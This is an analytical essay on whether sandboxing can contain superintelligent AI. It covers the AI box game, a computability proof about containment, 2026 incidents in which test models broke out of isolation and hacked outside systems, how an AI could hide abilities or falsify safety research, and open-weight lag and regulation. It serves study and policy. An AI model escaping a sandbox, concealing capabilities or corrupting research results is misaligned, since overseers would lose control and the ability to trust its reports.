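Yudkowsky tried to show by experiment that people can't be relied on to keep an AI contained. In his game, one player plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper. According to the rules summarised in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the gatekeeper must keep talking to the AI player by text for two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily types an agreed phrase that releases the AI. The AI player may not offer real bribes or make real threats.

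In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky reports that he played five times. The first two gatekeepers let him out, with $10 and $20 at stake. After other people offered him thousands of dollars, he played three more games. He won the first, lost the next two and gave up because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. The players had agreed to keep the conversations secret, and Yudkowsky has revealed only that he used no special trick and "just did it the hard way".

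Three wins in five games is very little evidence. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, the result would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. But they were people who cared enough about the question to bet on it, and because of the secrecy nobody else can judge what persuaded them. However, the LessWrong Wiki records that Justin Corwin, like Yudkowsky, talked gatekeepers into releasing him.

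*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* compares the game with real prisons, where guards rarely release prisoners voluntarily, even those smarter than they are. According to the essay, Yudkowsky probably couldn't talk his way out of a real cell in a few hours. A prison guard has colleagues, a duty and a job to lose, while the gatekeepers in the game risked only money they could afford to lose and knew that nothing dangerous was in the box. A developer's staff could also sleep on a decision or ask for advice, and the developer could require several people to approve any release.

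But the player in the box was only human and had only two hours. The games show that a determined person can be persuaded to open the box, but they give no useful estimate of how often a superintelligence would succeed against trained staff.

### A theorem about harmful programs

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) offers a mathematical proof based on Alan Turing's result about the halting problem.

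Some computer programs eventually stop, while others run forever. A halting checker would correctly determine which will happen for any program and input. Turing proved in 1936 that no such checker can exist. If one did, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself, then runs forever if the checker predicts it will stop and stops if the checker predicts it will run forever, so the prediction would be wrong either way.

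Alfonseca and colleagues show that a checker for harm would run into the same contradiction:

1. Suppose there is a harm checker. Given any program and input, it always determines correctly whether running the program would harm humans.
2. Choose any program T and any input I, and ask whether T stops.
3. Write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world so that this step harms nobody. If T ever finishes, the new program then does something that harms humans.
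4. The new program harms humans if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
5. Give the new program to the harm checker, without running it. The answer reveals whether T stops.
6. This works for every T and I, so the harm checker is also a halting checker. Turing proved that those cannot exist, so a harm checker cannot exist either.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the AI could run any program, that the state of the world could supply any input, and that at least one of the AI's possible actions harms humans. They define containment as a strategy that stops the AI from acting when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. Because containment would require a harm checker, they conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

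### What the theorem leaves open

The proof is valid, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence is already in a perfect box and ask whether human experts could verify that it is safe to let out. The theorem is therefore mainly about the decision to release the AI or act on its results, and it doesn't show that the box would fail.

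Their definition of containment also requires the strategy to block everything harmful and allow everything harmless. A developer can block everything harmful by accepting that some harmless things will be blocked too. For example, it could release only those results that somebody has proved harmless. This would hold back many good results, making the AI less useful but not unsafe. Chrome's sandbox similarly withholds the same permissions from all web pages, rather than trying to predict which ones contain malicious code.

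A result about all programs also doesn't prevent anyone from settling the question for a particular one. The paper's own example of a hard problem is the busy beaver, a very simple machine that writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can before it stops. No general method can identify the busy beavers of every size. When the paper came out, mathematicians had not identified the one with five states, because they could not prove that about forty rival machines would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge identified it with a computer-checked proof. A careful developer similarly needs a guarantee for only one system in one environment, and can design both to make the proof easier.

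Engineers already use formal verification to prove that some programs, such as those for train scheduling, behave correctly. Alfonseca and colleagues object that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. A superintelligence helping with epidemics or climate change would have to take in the state of the whole world, which is a good reason to doubt that anybody could verify the AI itself. But a developer could instead verify the sandbox, which is a far smaller and simpler program. The developer might prove that data can leave only through one channel of known capacity. That proof would hold whatever was running inside, provided that the hardware behaved as the proof assumed, though attackers sometimes find that it does not.

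A verified sandbox would still let the AI's answers through. If an answer were a design for a new drug or a large piece of software, reviewers would have to decide whether to use it. The theorem rules out a perfect general method for making such decisions, so they would have to rely on partial tests and their own judgement.

In the abstract of their 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues called containment impossible in principle. The published abstract claims this only about "total containment", and the paper now adds that the error rate can at best be made as small as one likes but never zero, so one mistake in a billion decisions would be consistent with the theorem. They also point out that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They doubt that we can assume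 the same practical safety for superintelligence, but accept that computability theory can't answer that question.

### Holding for a while

A sandbox could be worth having even if it would eventually fail. Chalmers thought confining a mind far beyond ours was probably hopeless, but he still recommended building the first systems in virtual worlds. He expected at least an initial period in which people could observe AIs somewhat above human level without giving them control over anything.

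*How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely*, a forum post, argues that a developer might be able to use a sandbox to keep an AI only modestly above human ability for long enough to learn how to make it safe. An AI that improves itself explosively needs time, data, hardware and the ability to modify its own code, and a sandbox can limit all of these. However, the developer would need to know how capable the AI was, and a misaligned AI could have reasons to hide some of its abilities.

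A sandbox can also provide a warning that an AI is trying to escape. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success. If nobody notices the failures, an AI that makes up to ten attempts has a 65% chance of getting out. If the staff detect the first failed attempt and switch the AI off for good, its chance is 10%. Good monitoring can therefore reduce the risk more than a somewhat stronger sandbox would. But a superintelligence might realise this and wait until it was nearly certain of success. Warnings are most likely to come from AIs that are capable enough to try to escape but not patient enough to wait.

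Somebody also has to act on the warning. Transformer reports that OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model from internal use after it misbehaved, improved the safeguards and then resumed using it. This is roughly how a sandbox is supposed to give developers time to fix problems, although OpenAI seems to have told the public about one of the incidents at least ten weeks after it happened. No law required the withdrawal, and a company further behind its rivals might have been less willing to stop.

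The AI could also do harm without leaving the sandbox. Transformer describes how a model that helps with research could alter some numbers, hide inconvenient results or lead its developers towards dead ends. If the research was about whether the model was safe, the developers could open a working sandbox because of false results.

### The test incidents of 2026

In 2026 some developers' sandboxes failed to contain systems well short of superintelligence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that models under test got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised another company's systems. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to the news agency Anadolu. Goncalves De Oliviera, in *What do the latest "rogue AI" security incidents mean for businesses?*,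 names Meta as a third company whose models have supposedly "gone rogue", though he is sceptical of that description. The UK AI Security Institute had similar trouble in its own tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, finding "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organizations", as quoted in Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*.

People disagree about how much this proves. The mathematician Häggström, in *Going rogue*, considers the OpenAI incident the clearest warning so far that AI is approaching a catastrophically dangerous level of ability. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for the world, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. O'Brien (2026), in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, thinks such breakouts reveal flawed evaluations, not rogue models. The computer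 scientist Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, blames the companies and calls it "spectacularly negligent" to let an agent with hacking tools run unmonitored for days. A commentator quoted by Fortune argued that Anthropic's agents had done exactly what people told them to do.

Part of the disagreement disappears if we separate misconfigured environments from escapes. A model escapes when it gets past a real barrier, whereas in a misconfigured environment the staff have left open a connection they believed was closed. Anthropic's incidents were misconfigurations, and the sceptics seem right that they reveal little about what AI can do to a well-built sandbox. According to OpenAI's own account, the attack on Hugging Face involved an escape. Better monitoring might have stopped it sooner, but the models still got through controls that OpenAI had set up to contain them.

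A staff mistake still adds as much to the overall risk as a clever escape, because a superintelligence would need only one way out. The companies involved were using sandboxes, as careful developers are supposed to. If they can misconfigure a test of a model whose hacking ability they already know about, they could make the same mistake with a superintelligence.

None of these models escaped permanently. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes breaking out, which has already happened, from full escape, which he considers hypothetical but perhaps not far off. A model that breaks out may still be running on its developer's computers, where the developer can switch it off. To escape fully, it would have to get its weights to other machines and keep running there. The leading models need a lot of expensive hardware, so an escaped copy would have to pay for computing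 power or steal it unnoticed. This is a real obstacle for current systems, but it would be a smaller one for a superintelligence, which might earn money easily or find a way to run on less hardware, and which might need to be out for only an hour to arrange somewhere to run permanently.

### What failures and successes imply

A sandbox that fails to hold a weak system would almost certainly fail to hold a stronger one that tried to escape, because the stronger system could do whatever the weaker one did. The developer can repair the fault, but that closes only the route the weaker system found.

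A successful test is less informative than a failed one, because a sandbox that is useless against a superintelligence might still hold today's models easily. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its sandbox would hold a superintelligence. Suppose also that the sandbox is certain to hold a current model if it would hold a superintelligence, and has an 80% chance of doing so otherwise. A successful test should then raise the developer's confidence only from 50% to about 56%, while a failure should reduce it to zero for that version of the sandbox. The increase should be smaller still if the model may not have tried to escape, either because it had no reason to or because it recognised the test and held back.

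Better evidence would come from keeping one sandbox unchanged and telling each new generation of models to break out of it. If newer models escaped more often, the trend would give some idea of when the sandbox would become useless. If no model escaped over several generations, even as the models became much better at breaking into other software, that would be some reason to think the sandbox could hold a stronger one. A formal proof of the sandbox's design would strengthen that evidence, especially if outside experts then attacked the hardware and failed.

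Such tests wouldn't cover persuasion or human error. To test persuasion, researchers could repeat Yudkowsky's game with a current model as the AI and a company's real staff as gatekeepers, using the company's real procedure for approving a release, and publish the transcripts. To measure human error, independent inspectors could count how often companies misconfigure the sandboxes they already use. If a weaker system permanently escaped from a properly configured sandbox, that would nearly prove that the same design could not hold a superintelligence, but no test on weaker systems could provide equally strong evidence that the design would hold one.

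## How long until others have the same capability, and what the delay buys

Even a perfect sandbox would restrain only the superintelligence inside it. If another developer built an equally capable system four months later and ran it without a sandbox, the careful developer would have gained four months. Much of the dispute over whether sandboxing is futile therefore depends on the capability lag, which is the time others take to reach a capability after the first developer does.

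The value of a delay depends on how people use it. If they fix the weaknesses that the AI could have attacked, the uncontained system that arrives later may do much less harm. Otherwise, containment has only postponed the catastrophe. In the model with k careful and m unconstrained projects, m grows as others catch up, while good preparation lowers h, the chance that an uncontained project causes a catastrophe.

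### How far behind the followers are

Several organisations measure the lag for current models, though nobody can measure it for superintelligence. Most of them compare the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, with open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run without a sandbox.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better than it. The average lag was four months. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. They generously counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they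 instead required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, still below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November.

The average difference in score was 8 points. The best closed score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress, which fits the stricter test better. The actual lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves. A lag counted from release dates leaves out the time a developer would spend testing a superintelligence in a sandbox before releasing it.

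In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models on one dangerous ability, hacking. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. The models also attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

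AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these tests. It also said the tests do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Other measurements from 2026 give similar results. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, compared GLM-5.2 with older closed models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, based on how long a task each model can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) give newer figures. Raschka counted the days open-weight models took to match earlier closed models' scores.

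| Source | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Mozilla, September | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | General | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

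The lag shows no steady trend. Epoch's figure for the general lag averaged three months up to October 2025 and then grew slightly, while AISI's figure for the hacking lag shrank.

A company that trains its own closed models can be much closer to the leader. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that by October Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index, at 166, and that newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place. If one of these companies decided not to use a sandbox, the careful ones might have only weeks before it matched their capability.

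Ordinary criminals are further behind because they also need hardware. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips, so most people who download the model can't run it. But criminals could rent the hardware, and smaller models are improving too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match the best closed models within a year.

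### Schneier's claims about cheaper models

Schneier's case for futility rests partly on his claim that Kimi K3 rivals its American competitors. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) contradicts this for the most serious attacks. The testers gave models 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. The best models turned an average of 20 into attacks that could run any code on the victim's machine, while Kimi K3 managed none. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

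But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, so it can sometimes take over a small, badly defended network if given initial access. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes another set of long attack scenarios that no publicly tested model could solve at the end of 2025. Closed models began solving some in early 2026, and by the summer Kimi K3 could too. Schneier was wrong to call the models rivals at hacking, but his estimate of a few months for the American lead was about right.

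He also argues that smaller models can equal the best ones with more sophisticated software around them. Giving a model more resources does help. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that take a person 3.1 hours, or 10.5 hours when researchers let it process five times as much text. The length of task had been doubling every 5.7 months, so the extra text processing was equivalent to about ten months of progress.

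However, the leader can also use better software and larger budgets. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini used their security company's software to run eight models, one at a time, in a search for flaws in a small web application. The open-weight models still trailed the best closed ones, though narrowly. Reproducing Mythos's findings, as Aisle did, is also easier than making the original discoveries, because the searcher already knows there is something to find.

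Whether attackers have a model good enough to do harm matters more to victims than whether the attackers have the best one. An AI company's stronger model helps a hospital only if somebody uses it to repair the hospital's network before the attack.

### Whether safeguards survive in open weights

The lag matters more because users can remove the safeguards on open-weight models. They can choose not to run a model's filters, and they can undo its refusal training by retraining it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have retrained thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. Retraining is often unnecessary. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers asked again until it complied.

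A more promising method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, because a model can't be talked into revealing something it never learned. Researchers have considerably reduced models' knowledge of biological risks this way. One team's filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training did, but it also removed many harmless documents. Another team found filtering ineffective for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole scientific field. It may not work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

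They add that enough retraining can undo the safeguards in any model, so developers can only hope to make retraining expensive. Filtering the training data looks even weaker for a superintelligence, which might work out for itself what its developer left out.

A developer also can't take back weights it has published. In April 2025, after testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month. A developer's last chance to prevent misuse is before publication. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That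 added little to the several months it already takes others to get the same capability.

### What people can do in the meantime

In a 2025 essay, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, called the delay before others can match a new AI capability an "adaptation buffer". She argued that a capability becomes much cheaper to reproduce soon after somebody first achieves it, so attempts to stop it from spreading will eventually fail. She concluded that governments should use the buffer to make society more resilient.

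The benefit of a delay is easiest to imagine for software, because defenders with access to the contained AI can use it to find flaws before attackers do, though somebody still has to fix them. By late May 2026, about 50 organisations had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws, according to *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched*.

The vendor must first write a patch to repair a flaw. Researchers usually give vendors up to 90 days before publishing the details, as The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* explains. The owners of the affected systems must then install the patch. Many fixes require downtime, and staff often test them first to avoid crashes. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that most cyberattacks use known flaws that companies haven't patched yet.

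Suppose a contained AI finds a serious flaw that affects 100,000 systems, its developer tells the vendor the same day, and attackers get an equally good AI five months later. If owners patch a share r of the systems still vulnerable each month, the share patched after t months is 1 − (1 − r)^t. The table compares a slow rate of 10% a month with a fast rate of 50%. All these numbers are illustrative.

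| Monthly repair rate | Patched by month five if the patch is ready at once | Patched by month five if the patch takes three months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 19% |
| 50% | 97% | 75% |

If the patch takes three months, attackers will find 81,000 vulnerable systems at the slow patching rate and 25,000 at the fast one. The developer would have to contain the capability for about 16 months to get 75% of systems patched at the slow rate. Faster patching therefore protects as many systems here as eleven extra months of lag would.

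The example is too optimistic in one respect, because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches and 21 patches for the core of Windows, the model built eight working attacks from each group. Anthropic's public models could do this too with their safeguards off, though less often. Epoch's researchers reported in October 2026 that even an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The safe interval for a flaw may therefore end when its fix becomes public, even if no attacker has an AI that could have found the flaw.

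AI could also speed up the repairs. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a possible future in which organisations use AI agents to find and patch flaws in their software without waiting for the vendor. These organisations would have to trust the agents to change systems they depend on.

Biological defences take longer. Within a few months, a government could stockpile masks and require companies that sell custom DNA to screen orders, but vaccines are slower. Regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. A five-month lag would help only if the factories and laboratories already existed.

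Institutions can be slow to act even when warned. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. But governments that believe forecasts and start preparing before a capability appears have more time than the lag alone would give them.

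### Hardening the world against a superintelligence

Patching known flaws may not be enough against a superintelligence, which could find new ones. The RAND paper *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* hypothesizes that people can still protect critical infrastructure. It recommends safeguards that don't depend on outthinking the attacker, such as air gaps, metal enclosures that block radio signals, slow data connections and encryption. It also suggests that many existing safeguards against human intruders might keep out an AI of any intelligence.

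The paper treats persuasion as a matter of chance, and proposes requiring several people to act together to bypass a control. If an AI had an independent 30% chance of persuading each of four guards, for instance, its chance of persuading all four would be 0.8%. But if one forged order or clever argument would work on either all of them or none, the chance would still be 30%.

Hardening has a big advantage over sandboxing because it would protect people from everybody's AI, including one released by a malicious owner. Critics of the paper agree and think hardening is worth pursuing, but they find RAND far too confident. The Stuxnet computer worm crossed an air gap more than fifteen years ago, and encryption doesn't help if somebody tricks the person who holds the key. Testing every safeguard thoroughly and repeatedly could take years, and AI might improve too quickly to leave that much time.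 An AI could also turn nuclear weapons, water supplies, power stations or self-driving cars against people, so all of these would need hardening. It might also invent a weapon that none of the safeguards were designed for.

The critics are right that existing safeguards aren't enough, since human attackers have already defeated many of them. RAND's idea is more plausible for a few very important systems, such as the controls of nuclear weapons, where governments can afford strict isolation and several guards. Protecting these systems would remove some, but not all, of the ways a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe.

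### Whether the lag would be similar for superintelligence

A leader that used its AI to do research might pull away from everyone else. If this made progress on Epoch's index ten times as fast as the current 14 points a year, a follower still four months behind would trail by about 47 points. That is more than the 40 points between the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and Gemini 4 Argon. The leader would have a much more capable system during those four months, and a careful leader might use it to design defences that people could not have designed in years. Epoch's index shows no sign of such an acceleration so far, since the best score has risen in roughly a straight line for two years.

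A leader that uses a strict sandbox would probably extend its lead more slowly, because an AI does research fastest when it can run experiments without waiting for people to check each one. A reckless leader would gain more from using AI to speed up research than a careful one would.

On the other hand, methods spread, and followers can use AI for research too. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that an open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4. But when OpenAI's o1-preview introduced a new kind of reasoning model in September 2024, the first really capable open-weight one followed four months later. The second lag was probably shorter because GPT-4 required an unusual amount of computing power, whereas o1-preview depended more on a new training method, which others could work out once they knew it was possible. If superintelligence also depends mainly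 on a new method, the lag could be short.

Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Chinese companies keep up mainly through their own work, not by distilling American models. If so, hiding the leading models' answers would not delay them much, and governments that want a longer delay would have to restrict something else, such as chips.

Mozilla calculates that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. This is hard to believe, because followers can catch up by copying the leader's methods but need better methods or more computing power to get ahead.

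The April 2026 jump in hacking ability offers a good test of how long others take to catch up. Testers could give each new open-weight model the 41 flaws in V8 and record when one first turns about 20 of them into complete attacks. They would need similar private tests for other abilities, and companies would have to disclose when they first had each ability internally. If the lag in months grew as leaders handed more of their research to AI, that would be evidence that leaders can extend their lead. If it stayed at four to seven months while progress accelerated, that would suggest methods were spreading quickly.

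It would also help to know how much defenders can achieve in that time. Researchers could measure how quickly owners install urgent patches, then have a contained AI attack copies of real power and hospital networks from before and after five months of repairs, and compare how often it succeeds.

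## Whether developers who refuse sandboxes can be stopped

The futility argument assumes that developers who don't want a sandbox will go without one. Governments could prevent that by requiring sandboxes, restricting the chips needed to train a superintelligence, threatening rival projects or banning superintelligence altogether. These measures affect different people, and most do little to stop someone who has already downloaded a model.

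### Laws in Europe and Illinois

The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can ask a provider for documents and information, according to *Article 91* on the Commission's website. It can also evaluate a model and request access to it, including its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* If an evaluation raises serious concern about a large-scale risk, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce that risk, according to *Article 93* on its website. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine for ignoring such a request is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

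The Act doesn't explicitly require a sandbox. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the risks, but they can choose how. The Commission could presumably ask for a sandbox after an evaluation found a danger. That might be too late with a superintelligence, because the developer could have been running it uncontained for months.

The European Commission explains that the rules apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. So a reckless company outside the EU has to comply if it wants European customers. But a company that kept a superintelligence for its own research might never place it on the market, and the Act exempts AI systems used only for military or national security purposes.

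Illinois has a stricter AI law than most US states. SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must be audited. These larger companies must also publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

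SB 315 doesn't explicitly require a sandbox either. An auditor can check that a company uses a sandbox if its framework promises one, but may have none to inspect if the framework relies on refusal training instead. The law could still help with carelessness, because somebody at the company has to write down how it would prevent a catastrophe. But a start-up funded by investors could build a superintelligence long before it earned $500 million a year.

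Competitors will also compare the fines with the cost of complying. The maximum penalty under the Illinois law is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor. The company in the earlier example earns $1 billion a year and would lose $10 million of it by using a sandbox. If it had promised a sandbox in its framework, breaking the promise and paying one Illinois fine would be cheaper than keeping it. The EU could fine the same company up to $30 million, which would outweigh the savings if the company expected a more than one-in-three chance of paying it.

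Neither law does much about malicious developers, who can work in secret and don't need European or Illinois customers. Someone who steals a model has no reason to file a risk framework. The Commission can order the recall of an open-weight model, but people who have downloaded it will still have their copies.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee all of this. Under the clause closest to containment, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the companies' controls should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical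 systems in unintended ways". A sandbox is an obvious way to do this, but the companies can use other methods.

The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

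An agreement like this could still help competitors who would use sandboxes if their rivals did. But each company's auditor reports to that company's own board, so its rivals may not find out whether it has kept its promises. OpenAI and Anthropic were already using sandboxes when they signed, and no Chinese company signed. So the accord has probably done little so far to reduce the number of unconstrained developers.

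### Proposals in Congress

Binding rules for the whole United States would have to come from Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November 2026, with a 56–44 majority in the Senate. That is short of the 60 votes usually needed to pass a bill over determined opposition and the 67 needed to override a veto. Trump has issued an executive order that rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release.

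AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not agreed on what to include. The leading proposals were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of the strongest models, mandatory incident reporting and transparency rules. Some lawmakers also wanted companies to keep a "kill switch" to stop their systems after a breach. Babcock and colleagues' container had a similar shutdown mechanism, but a switch is useful only while the AI is still running on computers the company controls.

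A bill called the FRONTIER Act may do more for containment. Lau and colleagues describe a rewrite, reported in November, that would add audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. The rewrite would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so Illinois might be able to keep its audits. The bill's Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.

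### Chips and data centres

A government can enforce a law only against developers it can find. Finding them is fairly easy at the frontier, because training needs so many chips. Suppose a model requires 10^26 operations, the Illinois threshold, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100. Training would then take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. The chips and their cooling would use roughly 40 megawatts, as much electricity as 30,000 American homes. Only a few companies can make such chips, and a site of this size is visible from space.

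*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Anyone selling the chips would need a licence that identifies them and the buyer, and the buyer would have to report any resale or move. Inspectors would count the chips in data centres, helped by tamper-evident cameras, and search satellite images for undeclared sites. A chip can also work out its own location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known places. It could shut down if somebody had taken it to a forbidden country, or if it did not receive regular authorisation.

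This would be a serious obstacle for a terrorist group or a small hostile state that wanted to train its own superintelligence, but less of one for a competitor that can buy chips legally. US export controls depend mainly on where the buyer is, so they restrict a Chinese company equally whether or not it would use a sandbox. In principle, a regulator could authorise chips only at sites where inspectors had approved the sandbox. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest authorisation for a different purpose, to make stolen and smuggled chips useless.

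The controls also depend on governments wanting to enforce them. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues gave the example of a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and secretly sends them to China. On 23 November 2026, the US Commerce Department put export restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months. According to the New York Times, the case passed to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, though Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

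Even official policy has changed direction several times. In December 2025, the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, enough for roughly thirty training runs like the one above at once. None had yet shipped, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address another gap that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Members of Congress were also trying to amend the annual defence bill to permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

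Falling computing requirements are a more lasting problem than smuggling. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a developer would need about 1,100 chips after three years instead of the 29,000. The training would then take about 4 × 10^24 operations, far below the Illinois threshold of 10^26. Governments could lower the threshold, but they would have many more developers to watch. Analysts cited in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* expect the number of models above even the 10^26 threshold to grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

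Somebody who downloads a model's weights doesn't need to train anything, and the 64 chips recommended for running Kimi K3 would fit in an ordinary server room. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want an international agreement against publishing the weights of models above certain levels of ability, such as that of an expert virologist. They also want companies to protect unpublished weights from terrorists and from employees who believe the weights should be free. But they think companies can't plausibly keep out a superpower's spies. Trying could take years and would drive away many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on.

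### Threats of sabotage

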